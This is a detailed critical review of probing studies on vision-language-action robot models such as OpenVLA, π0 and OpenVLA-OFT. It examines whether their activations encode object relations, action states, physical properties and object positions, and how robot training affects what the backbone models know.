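A probe can clearly beat guessing here without detecting relations in the picture, mainly because the tasks vary so little. Across the ten tasks, only the two black bowls change their starting places, and the robot always picks up one of them and puts it on the plate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the classification much easier and may explain why accuracy was high everywhere. They conclude that "more and better data is needed to test our hypotheses" and plan to vary the objects, layouts and goals.

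That admission is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that their data preparation leaves "no artificially inflated metrics" from trivial conditions. The filter removes labels that are constant across the whole dataset, but it keeps labels that are constant within each task and differ between tasks. A probe can predict these labels by identifying the task.

In LIBERO-Spatial, the instruction often states the relation that the probe is supposed to find. For example, when the instruction is to "pick up the black bowl on the ramekin", on(bowl_1, ramekin_1) is true at the start. If the second bowl has its own usual place in each task, the instruction also indirectly reveals where that bowl is. The activations can contain information from both the instruction and the picture, so a probe might detect the relation from the words alone.

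Once the robot grasps and moves the bowl, the instruction no longer describes the bowl's position, but in every successful run the bowl goes to the same plate. A probe given only the instruction and the elapsed time could therefore predict much of the object state without any image. Lu and colleagues did not train such a probe for comparison. They also did not train on nine tasks and test on the tenth, which would have shown whether the probes work for a placement absent from their training data.

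The probes can also predict the directional atoms correctly without detecting relations between objects. The plate always starts in the same place, so left-of(bowl_1, plate_1) depends only on the bowl's position.

### An action state with little more than one fact in it

At most five of the twelve action atoms can change, because the robot only ever picks up a black bowl and takes it to the plate. These are "grasped" for each bowl, and "should-move-towards" for each bowl and the plate. The others, such as grasped(ramekin_1), are always false and would not pass the filter.

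The values of the remaining three atoms are closely related. In all four frames of the team's example, grasped(bowl_1) is true exactly when should-move-towards(bowl_1) is false. should-move-towards(plate_1) has the same value as grasped(bowl_1) until the bowl reaches the plate. Except at the end of a run, all three atoms therefore indicate whether the gripper has closed on the bowl.

The camera image directly shows whether the robot's fingers are closed around a bowl. A probe that detected this would do well on both action predicates, even if OpenVLA had no representation of a next step. The high accuracy for should-move-towards is therefore not separate evidence that the model encodes subgoals.

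Failed runs could help separate "grasped" from closed fingers. If the fingers close beside the bowl, they look much as they do in a grasp, but grasped(bowl_1) is false and the arm should still move towards the bowl. If the bowl slips out on the way to the plate, the correct next step is again to move towards the bowl. The team collected only successful runs, so these situations appear only if OpenVLA made a mistake and recovered. At the 84.4 percent success rate that *VLA-InfoEntropy* (2026) reports for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, the team would have discarded around nine failures to collect 50 successes.

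### Why layer 0 did worse

Lu and colleagues suggest that accuracy is low at layer 0 because the first layer of Llama 2 encodes only low-level features, such as syntactic relations. But layer 0 is the input to Llama 2, before any of its 32 layers has passed information between tokens, so a word's vector there cannot yet encode the word's relation to other words.

A better explanation depends on which vector the probes read, which the paper does not specify. In OpenVLA's *modeling_prismatic.py*, the code that runs the model, the input sequence consists of a start token, the image patches, the words of the prompt and a fixed empty token, in that order. The model processes this sequence once to produce the first action token. For each of the remaining six, the code feeds in only the token just produced and reuses stored results for the earlier tokens.

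The probes could have read any of three vectors.

| Vector | Its content at layer 0 | What the low score at layer 0 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | the same numbers in every frame | this is the accuracy of guessing |
| Average of all tokens | image features mixed with the instruction's words | the facts are harder to read before Llama 2 processes them |
| Token fed in for the last action number | one motor command, for rotation | one command says little about the scene |

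If the probes were trained on the last token of the prompt, which is a common choice, their accuracy at layer 0 would be the majority baseline that the paper lacks. At that layer, the token contains no information from the image or the instruction. Its vector h is always the same, so Wh + b is too, and a probe can do no better than give the more common answer for each atom. Since the other layers did clearly better on every predicate, the probes would have beaten this baseline on every predicate, at least on average over its atoms.

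In that case, the difference would not show whether Llama 2 made the facts easier to read. From layer 1 onwards, attention can copy image features into the last token. Probe accuracy would rise as soon as this happened, even if the facts were just as easy to read from the vision encoders.

If the team averaged all tokens, layer 0 already contains the output of SigLIP and DINOv2. The better results at later layers would then be some evidence that Llama 2 made object and action states easier to read with a linear probe, but not evidence that its training caused the improvement.

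The third possibility affects how to read the result for "grasped". During the last pass, OpenVLA is about to output the command that opens or closes the gripper. A probe on a late layer might therefore be detecting that command, which usually matches whether the robot is holding the bowl.

### Why no early or late pattern appeared

According to Lu and colleagues, the easy data may have hidden a difference between layers. If nearly every layer scores above 0.90, there is little room for object states to score higher in some layers and action states in others.

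The hypotheses may also have been hard to confirm with this kind of probe. Each layer of Llama 2 adds its output to the vector it receives, so information from an early layer can remain readable much later. Accuracy for object states would fall in late layers only if those layers overwrote the information or made it harder to separate from the rest. The layer at which a fact first becomes readable would be more informative, but it also depends on which token is probed. For example, a relation might be readable from the image tokens at layer 3 but from the last token only at layer 10.

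The action labels were not well suited to testing the second hypothesis either. The team expected action states to become readable in later layers because planning a movement requires both the picture and the instruction. In their data, a closed gripper in the picture is enough to predict most action labels, so there was little reason to expect these labels to become readable later than the object labels.

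*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) reports that probes predicting state transitions from OpenVLA's layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 worked best in the middle layers and less well in the later ones. Predicting transitions is a different task from predicting a list of atoms, so this does not contradict the flat result across layers, but it makes it less likely that all of OpenVLA's layers are equally informative.

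### Connecting the probes to DIARC

The experiment uses a cognitive architecture called DIARC. Scheutz, Williams and colleagues describe it in *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture* as a set of components that handle tasks such as vision, language and arm control, run in parallel, and exchange logical expressions. An action in DIARC has conditions that must be true before, during and after it. For each condition, DIARC looks for an observer, a routine that checks the world. If it finds none, it consults its stored knowledge of the current situation. When a condition fails during an action, DIARC cancels the action and reports the reason.

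Scheutz and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up an object from a table and, to be sure it has succeeded, has to check that the object is in its hand and has left the table. Probes on a VLA model could in principle supply these facts. The reading for grasped(bowl_1) would be enough for the first check, but the second needs on-table(bowl_1), which Lu and colleagues dropped before training.

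The combined system works as follows:

1. The user chooses a command in DIARC's interface, and DIARC sends it to a server that runs the LIBERO simulator.
2. The server gives OpenVLA the command and the latest camera image, and the simulator carries out the action that OpenVLA returns.
3. The server also takes the activations from two layers, the one where probes read object states best and the one where they read action states best. The probes convert them into lists of zeros and ones.
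4. DIARC receives these lists and turns them into atoms. A 1 for "the bowl is grasped" becomes grasped(bowl_1) in its belief store, the collection of facts that it currently takes to be true.

The cycle repeats at every step. A web page shows the camera image, updated five to ten times a second, beside the list of atoms. Newly true atoms appear in green and newly false ones in red. After the run, the user can move a slider back to any moment and compare the image with the readings.

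The team suggest that DIARC could use the atoms to check subgoals, track progress and detect contradictions. For example, a bowl cannot be both on the plate and inside a drawer, so if the belief store contains both atoms, at least one must be wrong.

A contradiction may come from a probe error rather than a robot failure, because each atom has its own weights and the probe can produce incompatible outputs. For example, the bowl may be safely on the plate while the probe for "inside" is wrong. A check for contradictions would also miss some real failures. If the gripper closes on air and the probe still reports a grasp, DIARC will store grasped(bowl_1) and should-move-towards(plate_1), which are consistent with each other.

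Small error rates also add up when a system tracks many facts. If the probes read 50 atoms and each reading is right 95 percent of the time, DIARC's belief store will contain two or three false beliefs on average at every step. To use the store for safety checks, developers would have to know which atoms are reliable. They might also require a reading to persist for several steps before the system acts on it, which would reduce false alarms but delay real ones.

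Lu and colleagues show that the connection works, but they do not measure whether it helps. They do not report what share of failures it detects, how often it raises false alarms or whether it affects the robot's success rate. DIARC passes on the user's command and then only monitors, and the team leaves intervention to future work. They also do not compare the probes with a separate vision model. In the simulator, the detector functions already supply the correct atoms. The probes would become useful on a real robot, where no such functions exist, but the team did not test them on one.

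The paper describes the display as a way to check whether OpenVLA's "internal representation matches the environment". A mismatch could mean that OpenVLA represents the scene incorrectly or that the probe decodes that representation incorrectly. The display alone is not enough to tell which error occurred.

### Later work

The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 ICAD conference. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or the larger experiment the team planned, with varied objects and layouts. Later researchers have sometimes cited the result without mentioning its limits. According to *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), for example, linear probes on VLA models "reveal symbolic object and action states". The experiment used symbolic labels, but its results could not show that OpenVLA's own representations are symbolic.

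The Tufts group has continued to combine VLA models with symbolic methods, but in a different way. In *The Price Is Not Right* (2026), Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, including Lu and Scheutz, compared π0 with a system that plans in symbols and moves the arm with separately trained skills. They tested both on a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with blocks. With three blocks, the symbolic system solved 95 percent of the puzzles and the best version of π0 solved 34 percent. Neither system had been trained on complete four-block puzzles, of which the symbolic system solved 78 percent and π0 solved none.

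One version of π0 in this study received a sequence of short commands, such as "pick the blue block", and moved on to the next only after completing the current one. Deciding when each step was complete was a natural use for a probe, and Lu and colleagues had proposed reading the model's activations for this purpose. Duggan and colleagues used detectors in the simulator instead. For the symbolic system, they located the blocks with an image detector that they trained separately on pictures from the robot's two cameras.

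## Object properties: mass, fragility, material and category

The OpenVLA experiment included one object property, open(container), and barely tested it. Other properties should affect how a robot moves. It should grip a wine glass more softly than a hammer, and lift a full jug more steadily than an empty one. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), Xinnuo Xu probed seven VLA models for twelve properties. Five are physical: mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size. The others are category, material, sound, price, usual location, colour and disposability.

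The seven models are OpenVLA, π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.7, π0-FAST (a variant of π0 that outputs action tokens), SmolVLA (a small model with an action expert) and VLA-JEPA (which also learns to predict how the scene will develop).

### Labels from object names

Xu took 200 objects from OXE, a pooled collection of robot recordings, and 88 from DROID, another large set of real-robot demonstrations. The language model GPT-4.1 labelled the objects from their names alone. It chose labels for category, material, location, colour and disposability from fixed lists. For the seven properties that come in degrees, it compared every pair of objects within a dataset ("Which is more fragile?"), once in each order. Xu turned the results into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two objects' scores predicts how often one is ranked above the other.

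Xu compared the labels for seven properties with human reference data. The labels matched human judgements of size in 97 percent of pairs, measured weights in about 84 percent and human judgements of fragility in 81 percent. Xu did not check the labels for friction, price, location, colour or disposability in this way.

These labels describe typical objects. A full milk carton and an empty one get the same mass label because they share a name, and a toy apple is labeled as an apple.

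Each model received a camera frame from 30 percent of the way through a recording and the instruction "pick up the" followed by the object's name, but no information about the robot's state. Xu recorded the activations at every layer and averaged them separately over the name tokens, the tokens of each camera image and the action tokens. A single frame doesn't measure force, so a model can at best estimate what such an object usually weighs.

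### A probe that ranks two objects

For properties that come in degrees, the probe takes the activation vectors of two objects and computes

h = w · (xᵢ − xⱼ) + b

If h is positive, the probe predicts that object i ranks higher. Xu entered every training pair in both orders, which pushes b towards zero. The probe therefore in effect gives each object a single score, w · x, and compares the scores. Suppose a mass probe gives a spatula 0.2, an apple 0.9 and a hammer 0.7. It correctly ranks the spatula below both other objects but wrongly ranks the apple above the hammer, so its accuracy is two thirds, compared with one half for guessing.

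Xu held back 20 percent of the objects for testing. The test used every pair among 40 OXE objects (780 pairs) and among 15 DROID objects (105 pairs). Xu also chose the best layer using only the training objects. This design is stricter than that of Lu and colleagues, who trained and tested their probes on the same bowls and plate.

On average across the models, probes on the name tokens, both camera views and the action tokens scored above chance for all twelve properties. Probes on the name tokens scored best for ten of the twelve.

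| Property | Type of label | Agreement of labels with reference data | Accuracy above chance, from name tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | class | 0.83 | +0.41 |
| Material | class | 0.88 | +0.37 |
| Sound | rank | 0.96 | +0.31 |
| Price | rank | not checked | +0.30 |
| Fragility | rank | 0.81 | +0.19 |
| Mass | rank | about 0.84 | +0.19 |

Xu concludes that the models encode physical properties more weakly than the others, but the comparison with category and material exaggerates the difference. A ranking probe has a chance level of 0.5 and can gain at most 0.5 over it, while a probe that chooses among ten classes has a chance level of 0.1 and can gain up to 0.9. If there were ten categories, the category probe would have achieved 46 percent of its possible gain, compared with 38 percent for the mass probe. All five physical properties are tested by ranking, so the smaller possible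 gain applies to all of them.

Sound and price are fairer comparisons because they use the same ranking probe. Their accuracies of 0.81 and 0.80 are clearly higher than the 0.69 for mass and fragility. Errors in the labels may explain part of this gap. If GPT-4.1 orders 84 percent of pairs correctly by weight, a probe that ranked objects perfectly by their true weight would still score only about 0.84. Relative to that limit, the mass probe achieved 56 percent of the possible gain, compared with 67 percent for sound. Mass still trails sound, but by much less than it trails category in the raw figures.

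### Which properties shape the distances between objects

Xu also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which tests whether objects that are alike in some property have similar activations. The method comes from neuroscience. According to *Representational geometry*, it lets researchers compare two brain regions, or a brain and a computer model, without first matching individual neurons. They compute the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli in each system, then correlate the two lists of distances.

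Xu replaced one of the two systems with a property. Take the spatula, the apple and the hammer again, with mass scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and suppose a model produces the activation distances in the last column:

| Pair | Difference in mass score | Different category? | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatula and apple | 0.3 | yes (1) | 0.30 |
| Apple and hammer | 0.5 | yes (1) | 0.35 |
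| Spatula and hammer | 0.8 | no (0) | 0.10 |

The activation distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The RSA score is the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values. The mass differences rank 1, 2, 3 from smallest to largest, and the activation distances rank 2, 3, 1. The mass score is therefore 1 − 6(1 + 1 + 4)/(3 · 8) = −0.5. The category score is 0.87, because the activation vectors for the two tools are close together and the apple's is far from both.

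A linear probe might still rank these three objects perfectly by mass, because it needs only one direction in activation space along which they line up in the right order. RSA combines all directions, so the properties that cause the largest differences dominate the score.

Xu found the highest RSA scores for the name tokens in location (0.29) and material (0.28), and no physical property exceeded 0.21. Price scored highest for both camera views (0.28 and 0.31), followed by deformability, a physical property (0.18 and 0.26). Fragility scored zero or below for the images and the action tokens, although probes could decode it from both.

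A network can make substantial use of a property that has a low RSA score. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one complicated, and did both perfectly on new data. The simple feature explained more than half of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the complicated one explained only about 5 percent. Under RSA, this network looked very similar to one trained on the simple feature alone.

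A linear probe would have found both features in that layer, because the network's own last step was a linear classifier. So the example undermines conclusions from RSA more than those from probes. But Xu's probes learned from at most 400 pairs per dataset, while OpenVLA's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and they could not detect a nonlinear code for mass. Their modest scores are therefore a lower bound on what the activations contain.

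### Word meaning or sight

The name tokens may score high because GPT-4.1 derived the labels from the objects' names, which those tokens contain. A probe could succeed because the language model inside the VLA associates "hammer" with weight and metal, even if the camera image contributes nothing.

Language models trained only on text contain some information about objects' mass. In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to predict an object's mass from sentences such as "The hammer is heavy", using twelve ranges that each cover a different order of magnitude. The probe on BERT chose the right range for 33 percent of objects, compared with 15 percent for a baseline that ignored the object. Zhang and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 54 percent, because many names cover things of very different weights.

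In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) compared text and image models by training probes for 278 attributes, such as "is dangerous" and "tastes good", and testing them on objects absent from the training data. On a score corrected for guessing, the text-only model Gemma reached 49.8, the image encoder SigLIP 50.1, and a SigLIP with random weights 15.4. PaliGemma, the backbone of the three π models in Xu's study, combines Gemma and SigLIP, so its tokens for an object's name could carry much of this information before the model processes any image.

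These results also qualify an argument in *Position* (2026), a paper on physical reasoning in VLA models. *Position* argues that mass and friction cannot be recovered from static images and text because such data do not show what happens when someone acts on an object. This is convincing for the weight of a particular closed carton. But people write about how much a milk carton usually weighs, so a model could learn that from text, and Xu's labels concern only the usual weight.

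Xu did not rerun the name-token probes with a blank image or a picture of a different object to separate word meaning from visual information. In π0.5, but not in OpenVLA, the image tokens can also take in information from the instruction, so a probe on them may be detecting the object's name. Separate scores for each model would help, but Xu reports only averages over models.

A probe for one property may also be detecting another. Oneata and colleagues note that things that taste good are all foods, so a probe for "tastes good" may just detect food. In Xu's data, a probe that distinguished tools from foods would rank many pairs correctly by mass, and one that detected electrical appliances would do well on both sound and price. To rule this out, both objects in each test pair would have to come from the same category.

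### How robot training changed the scores

Xu ran the same probes on the vision-language models on which the seven VLA models are based. After robot training, probes on the name tokens scored lower for eleven of the twelve properties. Scores fell by 0.10 for fragility, 0.08 for mass and 0.07 for deformability, three of the four largest drops. But scores from the third-person camera's image tokens rose by an average of 0.02, with the largest gain, 0.08, for mass and a gain of 0.03 for fragility.

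The data are too thin to show that robots learn about weight by watching themselves lift things. Each DROID test object appears in 14 of the 105 pairs, so ranking one object badly can lower the score on that dataset by up to 13 percentage points. Averaging over seven models doesn't remove this risk, because all of them are tested on the same objects. Xu gives no error bars for the probe scores. Scores for the name tokens fell in eleven of twelve cases, which suggests a real decline even though the properties are correlated. It is much less certain which properties declined most, or whether the gain for mass in the images is real.

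The average also mixes models that changed in different ways. Three of the seven started from PaliGemma, so that backbone counts three times. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how far robot training changed the similarity structure of two models' activations. The text representations changed most in π0.5, while in OpenVLA the visual representations changed and the text ones stayed largely intact. Xu's pattern of weaker name tokens and stable image tokens may therefore fit PaliGemma-based models better than OpenVLA.

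Robot training changed the distances between objects only slightly. Xu ranked the twelve properties by RSA score before and after training, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 for the name tokens and 0.97 for the images. Further training on LIBERO did not make the physical properties more prominent either. In the third-person images, their RSA scores fell by an average of 0.04, while those of the other properties rose by 0.03. This comparison uses only 13 objects, too few to train a probe.

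### Full cartons and full mugs

To test whether the models act on an object's weight, Xu made familiar LIBERO objects heavier. LIBERO gives every object the same density, so its mugs and cartons weigh about as much as empty ones. Xu added the mass of realistic contents, which made the containers 8 to 25 times heavier without changing their shape or starting position. Six of the seven models, all except GR00T N1.7, attempted 23 tasks, 20 times per task in each condition.

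In 13 tasks the containers were closed, so only the instruction could reveal the contents. The milk task had four versions:

| Version | Name in the instruction | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the milk | 31.7 g |
| Rephrase | the carton of milk | 31.7 g |
| Empty | the empty carton of milk | 31.7 g |
| Full | the full carton of milk | 308.9 g |

Success fell in the "full" version for every model, from 0.71 to 0.12 for SmolVLA and from 0.81 to 0.49 for OpenVLA. Most of this loss came from the wording, since success fell nearly as much in the "rephrase" and "empty" versions and was never more than 0.08 lower in "full" than in "empty". π0.5 and VLA-JEPA stayed within 0.05 of their original success in every version.

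The other ten tasks used open mugs and bowls. Xu kept the instruction the same and rendered coffee or soup inside the container. Success fell from 0.93 to 0.74 for π0-FAST and from 0.90 to 0.77 for π0.5. In these tasks Xu changed the look and the weight together and never showed coffee without adding its mass, so either change could have caused the losses.

Success alone can't show whether a model adjusted its movements, so Xu examined the lift itself. People lift heavier objects later and more slowly. Xu took the ten commands that each model issued from the moment the gripper closed and calculated

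R = d(original, changed) / ½[d(original, original) + d(changed, changed)]

where d is the average difference between the commands of two attempts. The same model never moves in exactly the same way twice, and R compares the effect of the change with this ordinary variation. A value of 1 means that the change made no difference beyond it.

Most values of R were close to 1, with three exceptions. For vertical movement, SmolVLA reached 1.38 when the instruction called the container full, 1.35 when it called the container empty, and 1.40 when Xu only rephrased the name. It lifted more slowly in all three cases, so it was reacting to the unfamiliar wording. π0-FAST (1.33) and VLA-JEPA (1.15) reacted to the visible coffee or soup, but they lifted the heavier container faster in all ten tasks, whereas a person would lift it more slowly.

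Xu's experiment supports the claim that these models do not lift more carefully when words or pictures indicate a heavier object. This is narrower than Xu's conclusion that the physical properties "are not connected to motion generation". Xu did not probe the activations during these attempts, so it is unknown whether "full carton" changed the mass that a probe would decode. Xu also did not test whether editing the activations would change the lift.

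The task also did little to require the models to adapt their lift to weight. With closed containers, success was at most 0.08 lower for "full" than for "empty", so the usual lift worked nearly as well for both. With open containers, success fell by up to 0.19, though the change in the image may explain part of the drop. In LIBERO's training data, mass depends only on volume, and no demonstration shows a full carton lifted differently from an empty one. Xu makes a similar point about robot data in general, which mainly record whether a task succeeded and may favour a single motion for many objects. A fairer test of whether the models can use weight would be to train them on demonstrations in which the right lift depends on it.

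### What else robot training weakens

The fall in Xu's name-token scores fits a wider pattern in which models trained for action do worse on questions their original backbones could answer. The measured loss of knowledge depends heavily on how researchers test for it.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it is built on. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board that showed a named colour, shape or sign. Prismatic received a still image of the same scene and had to answer in words whether that board was present and, if so, where.

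| What the board shows | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Weather symbol | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Traffic sign | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Public information sign | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Placing a carrot is harder than giving an answer, but that difficulty cannot explain the whole gap, because the colour task required the same movement and OpenVLA matched Prismatic on it. The paper suggests that OpenVLA retains knowledge of colour because colour is useful for control and common in robot data, while traffic signs are absent from such data.

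The loss was much smaller in their probes. A linear classifier on OpenVLA's image features sorted photographs into 100 categories with 79.9 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 77.5 percent after OpenVLA was fine-tuned further on robot tasks. The comparison does not include Prismatic, so it does not measure any loss from the original robot training.

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026), a second study from an overlapping team, used a larger set of questions. Seven VLA models answered 1,720 two-choice questions by placing a cube on one of two pictures. For "Put the cube on dryer grass", for example, the model had to pick which of two pictures showed dryer grass. Each question appeared twice, with the pictures swapped, so a model that always chose the left side would score 50 percent.

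OpenVLA scored 89 percent on colour and 64 percent on shape, but only 52 percent on animals and plants and 50 percent on celebrities, where Prismatic had scored 82 and 99 percent. On questions about the attributes and states of objects, which come closest to Xu's properties, OpenVLA was at chance, with 51 and 49 percent. Prismatic had scored only 59 and 61 percent on these, so there was little knowledge to lose. The study cannot show what π0 lost, because PaliGemma scored about 50 percent in every category. PaliGemma may have failed at the answer format, since the models built from it can tell colours apart.

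The models sometimes retained the relevant information even when they placed objects wrongly. On a subset of categories that included attributes and states, linear probes recovered the correct side from OpenVLA's best backbone layer with 69 percent accuracy on average, while its placements were at chance. Probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the end. In π0, it fell from 65 percent in the backbone to 55 percent in the action expert. Taking the best of many layers inflates these figures somewhat, but the gap between probe accuracy and placement accuracy is wide, as it is for the object named in the instruction.

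The largest losses appear when models have to answer in words. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) asked PaliGemma and two models built from it ordinary questions about photographs. Accuracy was 53.8 percent for PaliGemma, 9.9 for π0-FAST and 8.2 for π0.5. On questions about objects' attributes in robot scenes, accuracy was 32.4 percent for PaliGemma, 3.8 for π0-FAST and 0 for π0.5. These figures overstate the loss of knowledge, because the two derived models had also largely lost the ability to write sentences. When asked to describe a scene, π0.5 produced relevant fragments such as "Kitchen pan" instead of a description.

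Developers have several ways to limit the damage. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) calls the evidence on whether web knowledge survives thin, and regards an experiment by Driess and colleagues as the clearest controlled result. In that experiment, a new action expert damaged the backbone when its training signal could change the backbone's weights. Blocking that signal and continuing to train the backbone on images and text made training faster and improved generalisation. π0.5 comes from this line of work, so its score of 8.2 percent shows that the method does not guarantee usable answers in words.

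Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues instead added a penalty during fine-tuning that kept OpenVLA's middle layers similar to a separate, frozen image encoder. Accuracy on the 100 photograph categories rose to 82.1 percent, and success on LIBERO-Long rose from 76.8 to 89.4 percent. On the boards, results improved for colour and shape but not for most of the signs and symbols.

Aissi and colleagues repaired already trained models by mixing PaliGemma's original weights back in. They divided the difference between the two sets of weights into many components and learned how much of each to keep. The merged π0.5 answered 48.7 percent of the photograph questions and 19.5 percent of those about attributes, and its success rate on three LIBERO suites stayed within three points of the original model's. The result shows that one network can hold most of this knowledge and still control the arm, but not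 that π0.5 had retained the knowledge, since PaliGemma's weights may have supplied it.

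## Object positions and relations between objects

An object's position and its relations to other objects change as the robot works, unlike its mass. A relation such as left-of(bowl, plate) involves two objects, but a probe may not have to detect both, depending on how the researchers laid out the table.

Suppose the plate always stands 20 centimetres from the left edge. Then left-of(bowl, plate) is true exactly when the bowl's own distance from that edge, x_bowl, is below 20. If the activations h contain this distance in linear form, so that x_bowl = u · h + c for some weights u and offset c, the probe

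ŷ = σ(k(20 − u · h − c))

gets every frame right for any positive k. It is an ordinary linear probe with W = −ku and b = k(20 − c). The plate appears only as the constant 20 inside the offset, so the probe would give the same answers if someone moved the plate or took it away. The directional relations in Lu and colleagues' OpenVLA experiment reduce to a coordinate in this way.

If both objects move, the relation is true when x_bowl − x_plate is negative. A linear probe then needs one set of weights to read the bowl's position and another to read the plate's, and it has to subtract the second reading from the first. The two positions alone are not enough, because if one object is at 15 centimetres and the other at 30, the answer depends on which one is the bowl.

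Even when both objects move, a probe can score well without making this comparison. If the bowl and the plate are each equally likely to be anywhere along the table, a probe that uses only the bowl's position and predicts "left" whenever the bowl is in the left half is right 75 percent of the time. If the plate stays within the middle tenth of the table, the same probe is right 97.5 percent of the time. A relation probe on varied layouts therefore has to outperform both the majority baseline and a probe for one object's position.

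### Keeping track of which object is where

Averaging tokens can erase the information that a relation probe needs. As a simple model, suppose that the vector for each object is the sum of a part for its identity and a part for its position:

h_bowl = f_bowl + g · x_bowl

h_plate = f_plate + g · x_plate

The average of the two contains only the sum x_bowl + x_plate. If the bowl and the plate trade places, the average stays the same, so no probe can detect the swap from it. Researchers call keeping each property attached to its object the binding problem. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) treats spatial relations as a case of this problem and cites evidence that models trained to match images with captions combine concepts nearly additively.

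The swap remains detectable if the model uses a different direction for each object's position, with g_bowl in place of g for the bowl and g_plate for the plate. A probe can then read both positions from the average, but its weights work only for bowls and plates. Alternatively, researchers can keep the two vectors apart and train the probe on their difference:

w · (h_bowl − h_plate) = (w · g)(x_bowl − x_plate) + w · (f_bowl − f_plate)

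If w ignores the identity parts, the last term vanishes and the same probe works for any two objects.

When two objects both move, a linear probe cannot detect whether they are near each other from their positions alone. Suppose each object is at either 0 or 1. They are near each other at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and far apart at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and no straight line separates the first two points from the other two. If a linear probe does detect nearness, the activations must already contain something like the distance between the objects. But nearness is symmetric, so the probe can succeed even if the activations don't record which object is which.

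### ProbeAct: object positions in OpenVLA-OFT

*ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed position experiment on a VLA model. They wanted to correct OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, when it reaches for the wrong place. They tested this on LIBERO-plus, which alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, including changes to the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the lighting and the layout of the objects.

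The probe reads the front camera's image tokens at layer 8. The team averaged their 16 by 16 grid down to 4 by 4, which keeps the rough layout of the image and leaves 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Principal component analysis, a linear compression, reduces these to 1,024 numbers in total, and a network with four hidden layers predicts positions from them. The hidden layers have 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 units, so the probe has nearly five million weights. A linear probe for one coordinate of one object would need about a thousand on the same input.

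ProbeAct trains its probe on 50,000 sets of activations saved while running OpenVLA-OFT in the simulator, each with the true positions of the objects that matter to the task. The probe has a fixed number of output slots, each with three coordinates and a confidence score, and ProbeAct ignores slots with a confidence below 0.5.

The slots have no object names. During training, the loss function pairs the predicted points with the true ones in whatever way fits best, so a slot may hold the bowl in one frame and the plate in the next. Separate software tracks each point by matching it to the closest point in the previous frame. In the earlier example, the probe outputs 15 and 30 but not which one is the bowl, so its output alone is not enough to compute left-of(bowl, plate).

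Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on other layers and other ways of combining tokens. These are the R² values for three of the six layers they tested:

| Layer | 4 × 4 image grid | Average of image tokens | Average of language tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.968 | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.815 |
| 20 | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.921 | 0.886 |
| 28 | 0.934 | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.861 |

The grid did best at every layer, so the rough map helps. But the score, R², compares the probe with always guessing the average position over all validation data, and a probe can beat that guess just by recognising the task. For example, if object positions had a standard deviation of 15 centimetres across all tasks but only 3 within each task, guessing each task's average position would give an R² of 1 − 9/225, or 0.96.

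### Whether the probe or the policy finds the object

A test on 300 episodes with changed layouts is harder to pass by recognising the task alone. The team compared the probe's error with how far the robot's hand was from the target object when the gripper first closed.

| Episodes | Probe's error | Hand's distance from the object |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.9 cm | 23.6 cm |
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
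| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

The paper's text gives the probe's error in failed episodes as 12.4 centimetres, but the table gives 10.4. Assuming the figures are averages, the overall error of 6.9 in the first row means that 50 percent of the episodes succeeded if the table is right, and 61 percent if the text is right. The hand's distances imply 42 percent, so the table's figure fits better, though not exactly.

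Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the object's position accurately and that the failure lies "exclusively within the action head", the part that turns activations into movements. "Exclusively" is doubtful, because the probe's error is three times as large in failed episodes as in successful ones, and a hand that aimed 10 centimetres from the centre of a mug would usually miss it.

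The comparison also favours the probe. It had five million weights and was trained on 50,000 examples labelled with true positions, while the policy was trained only to imitate movements. The paper does not state whether the probe's training runs included altered layouts. If they did, the probe, unlike the policy, was trained on displaced objects.

With that much capacity, the probe itself may be working out the object's position from ordinary image features. Accuracy was highest at layer 8, the shallowest layer tested, and fell with depth, as would be expected if the vision encoders supplied the position and the language model added nothing. Training the same probe on the encoders' output would show whether this is so, but the team did not report that test. *CueClash* (2026) shows the value of such a baseline by comparing a map of object positions decoded from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B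 with exact measurements from the 2D image. The layout decoded from the model's activations was no sharper than the one in the image.

Another useful baseline would be to guess that the object is in its usual place. If the arm went to that place in failed episodes, as the team believes, the objects had moved roughly 30 centimetres, and this guess would be off by about the same distance. An error of 10.4 centimetres would then be good evidence that the probe uses the current image. The paper does not report how far the objects had moved.

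The experiment thus supports the claim that OpenVLA-OFT's activations contain a usable estimate of the relevant objects' positions, even in many episodes where the arm goes elsewhere. It does not establish whether the model itself computes a position in the form the probe outputs.

### What the correction does with the position

ProbeAct monitors the robot for failed grasps. If the gripper closes completely, there is nothing between the fingers. If the hand rises and the probe's estimate of the object's height stays the same, the object is still on the table.

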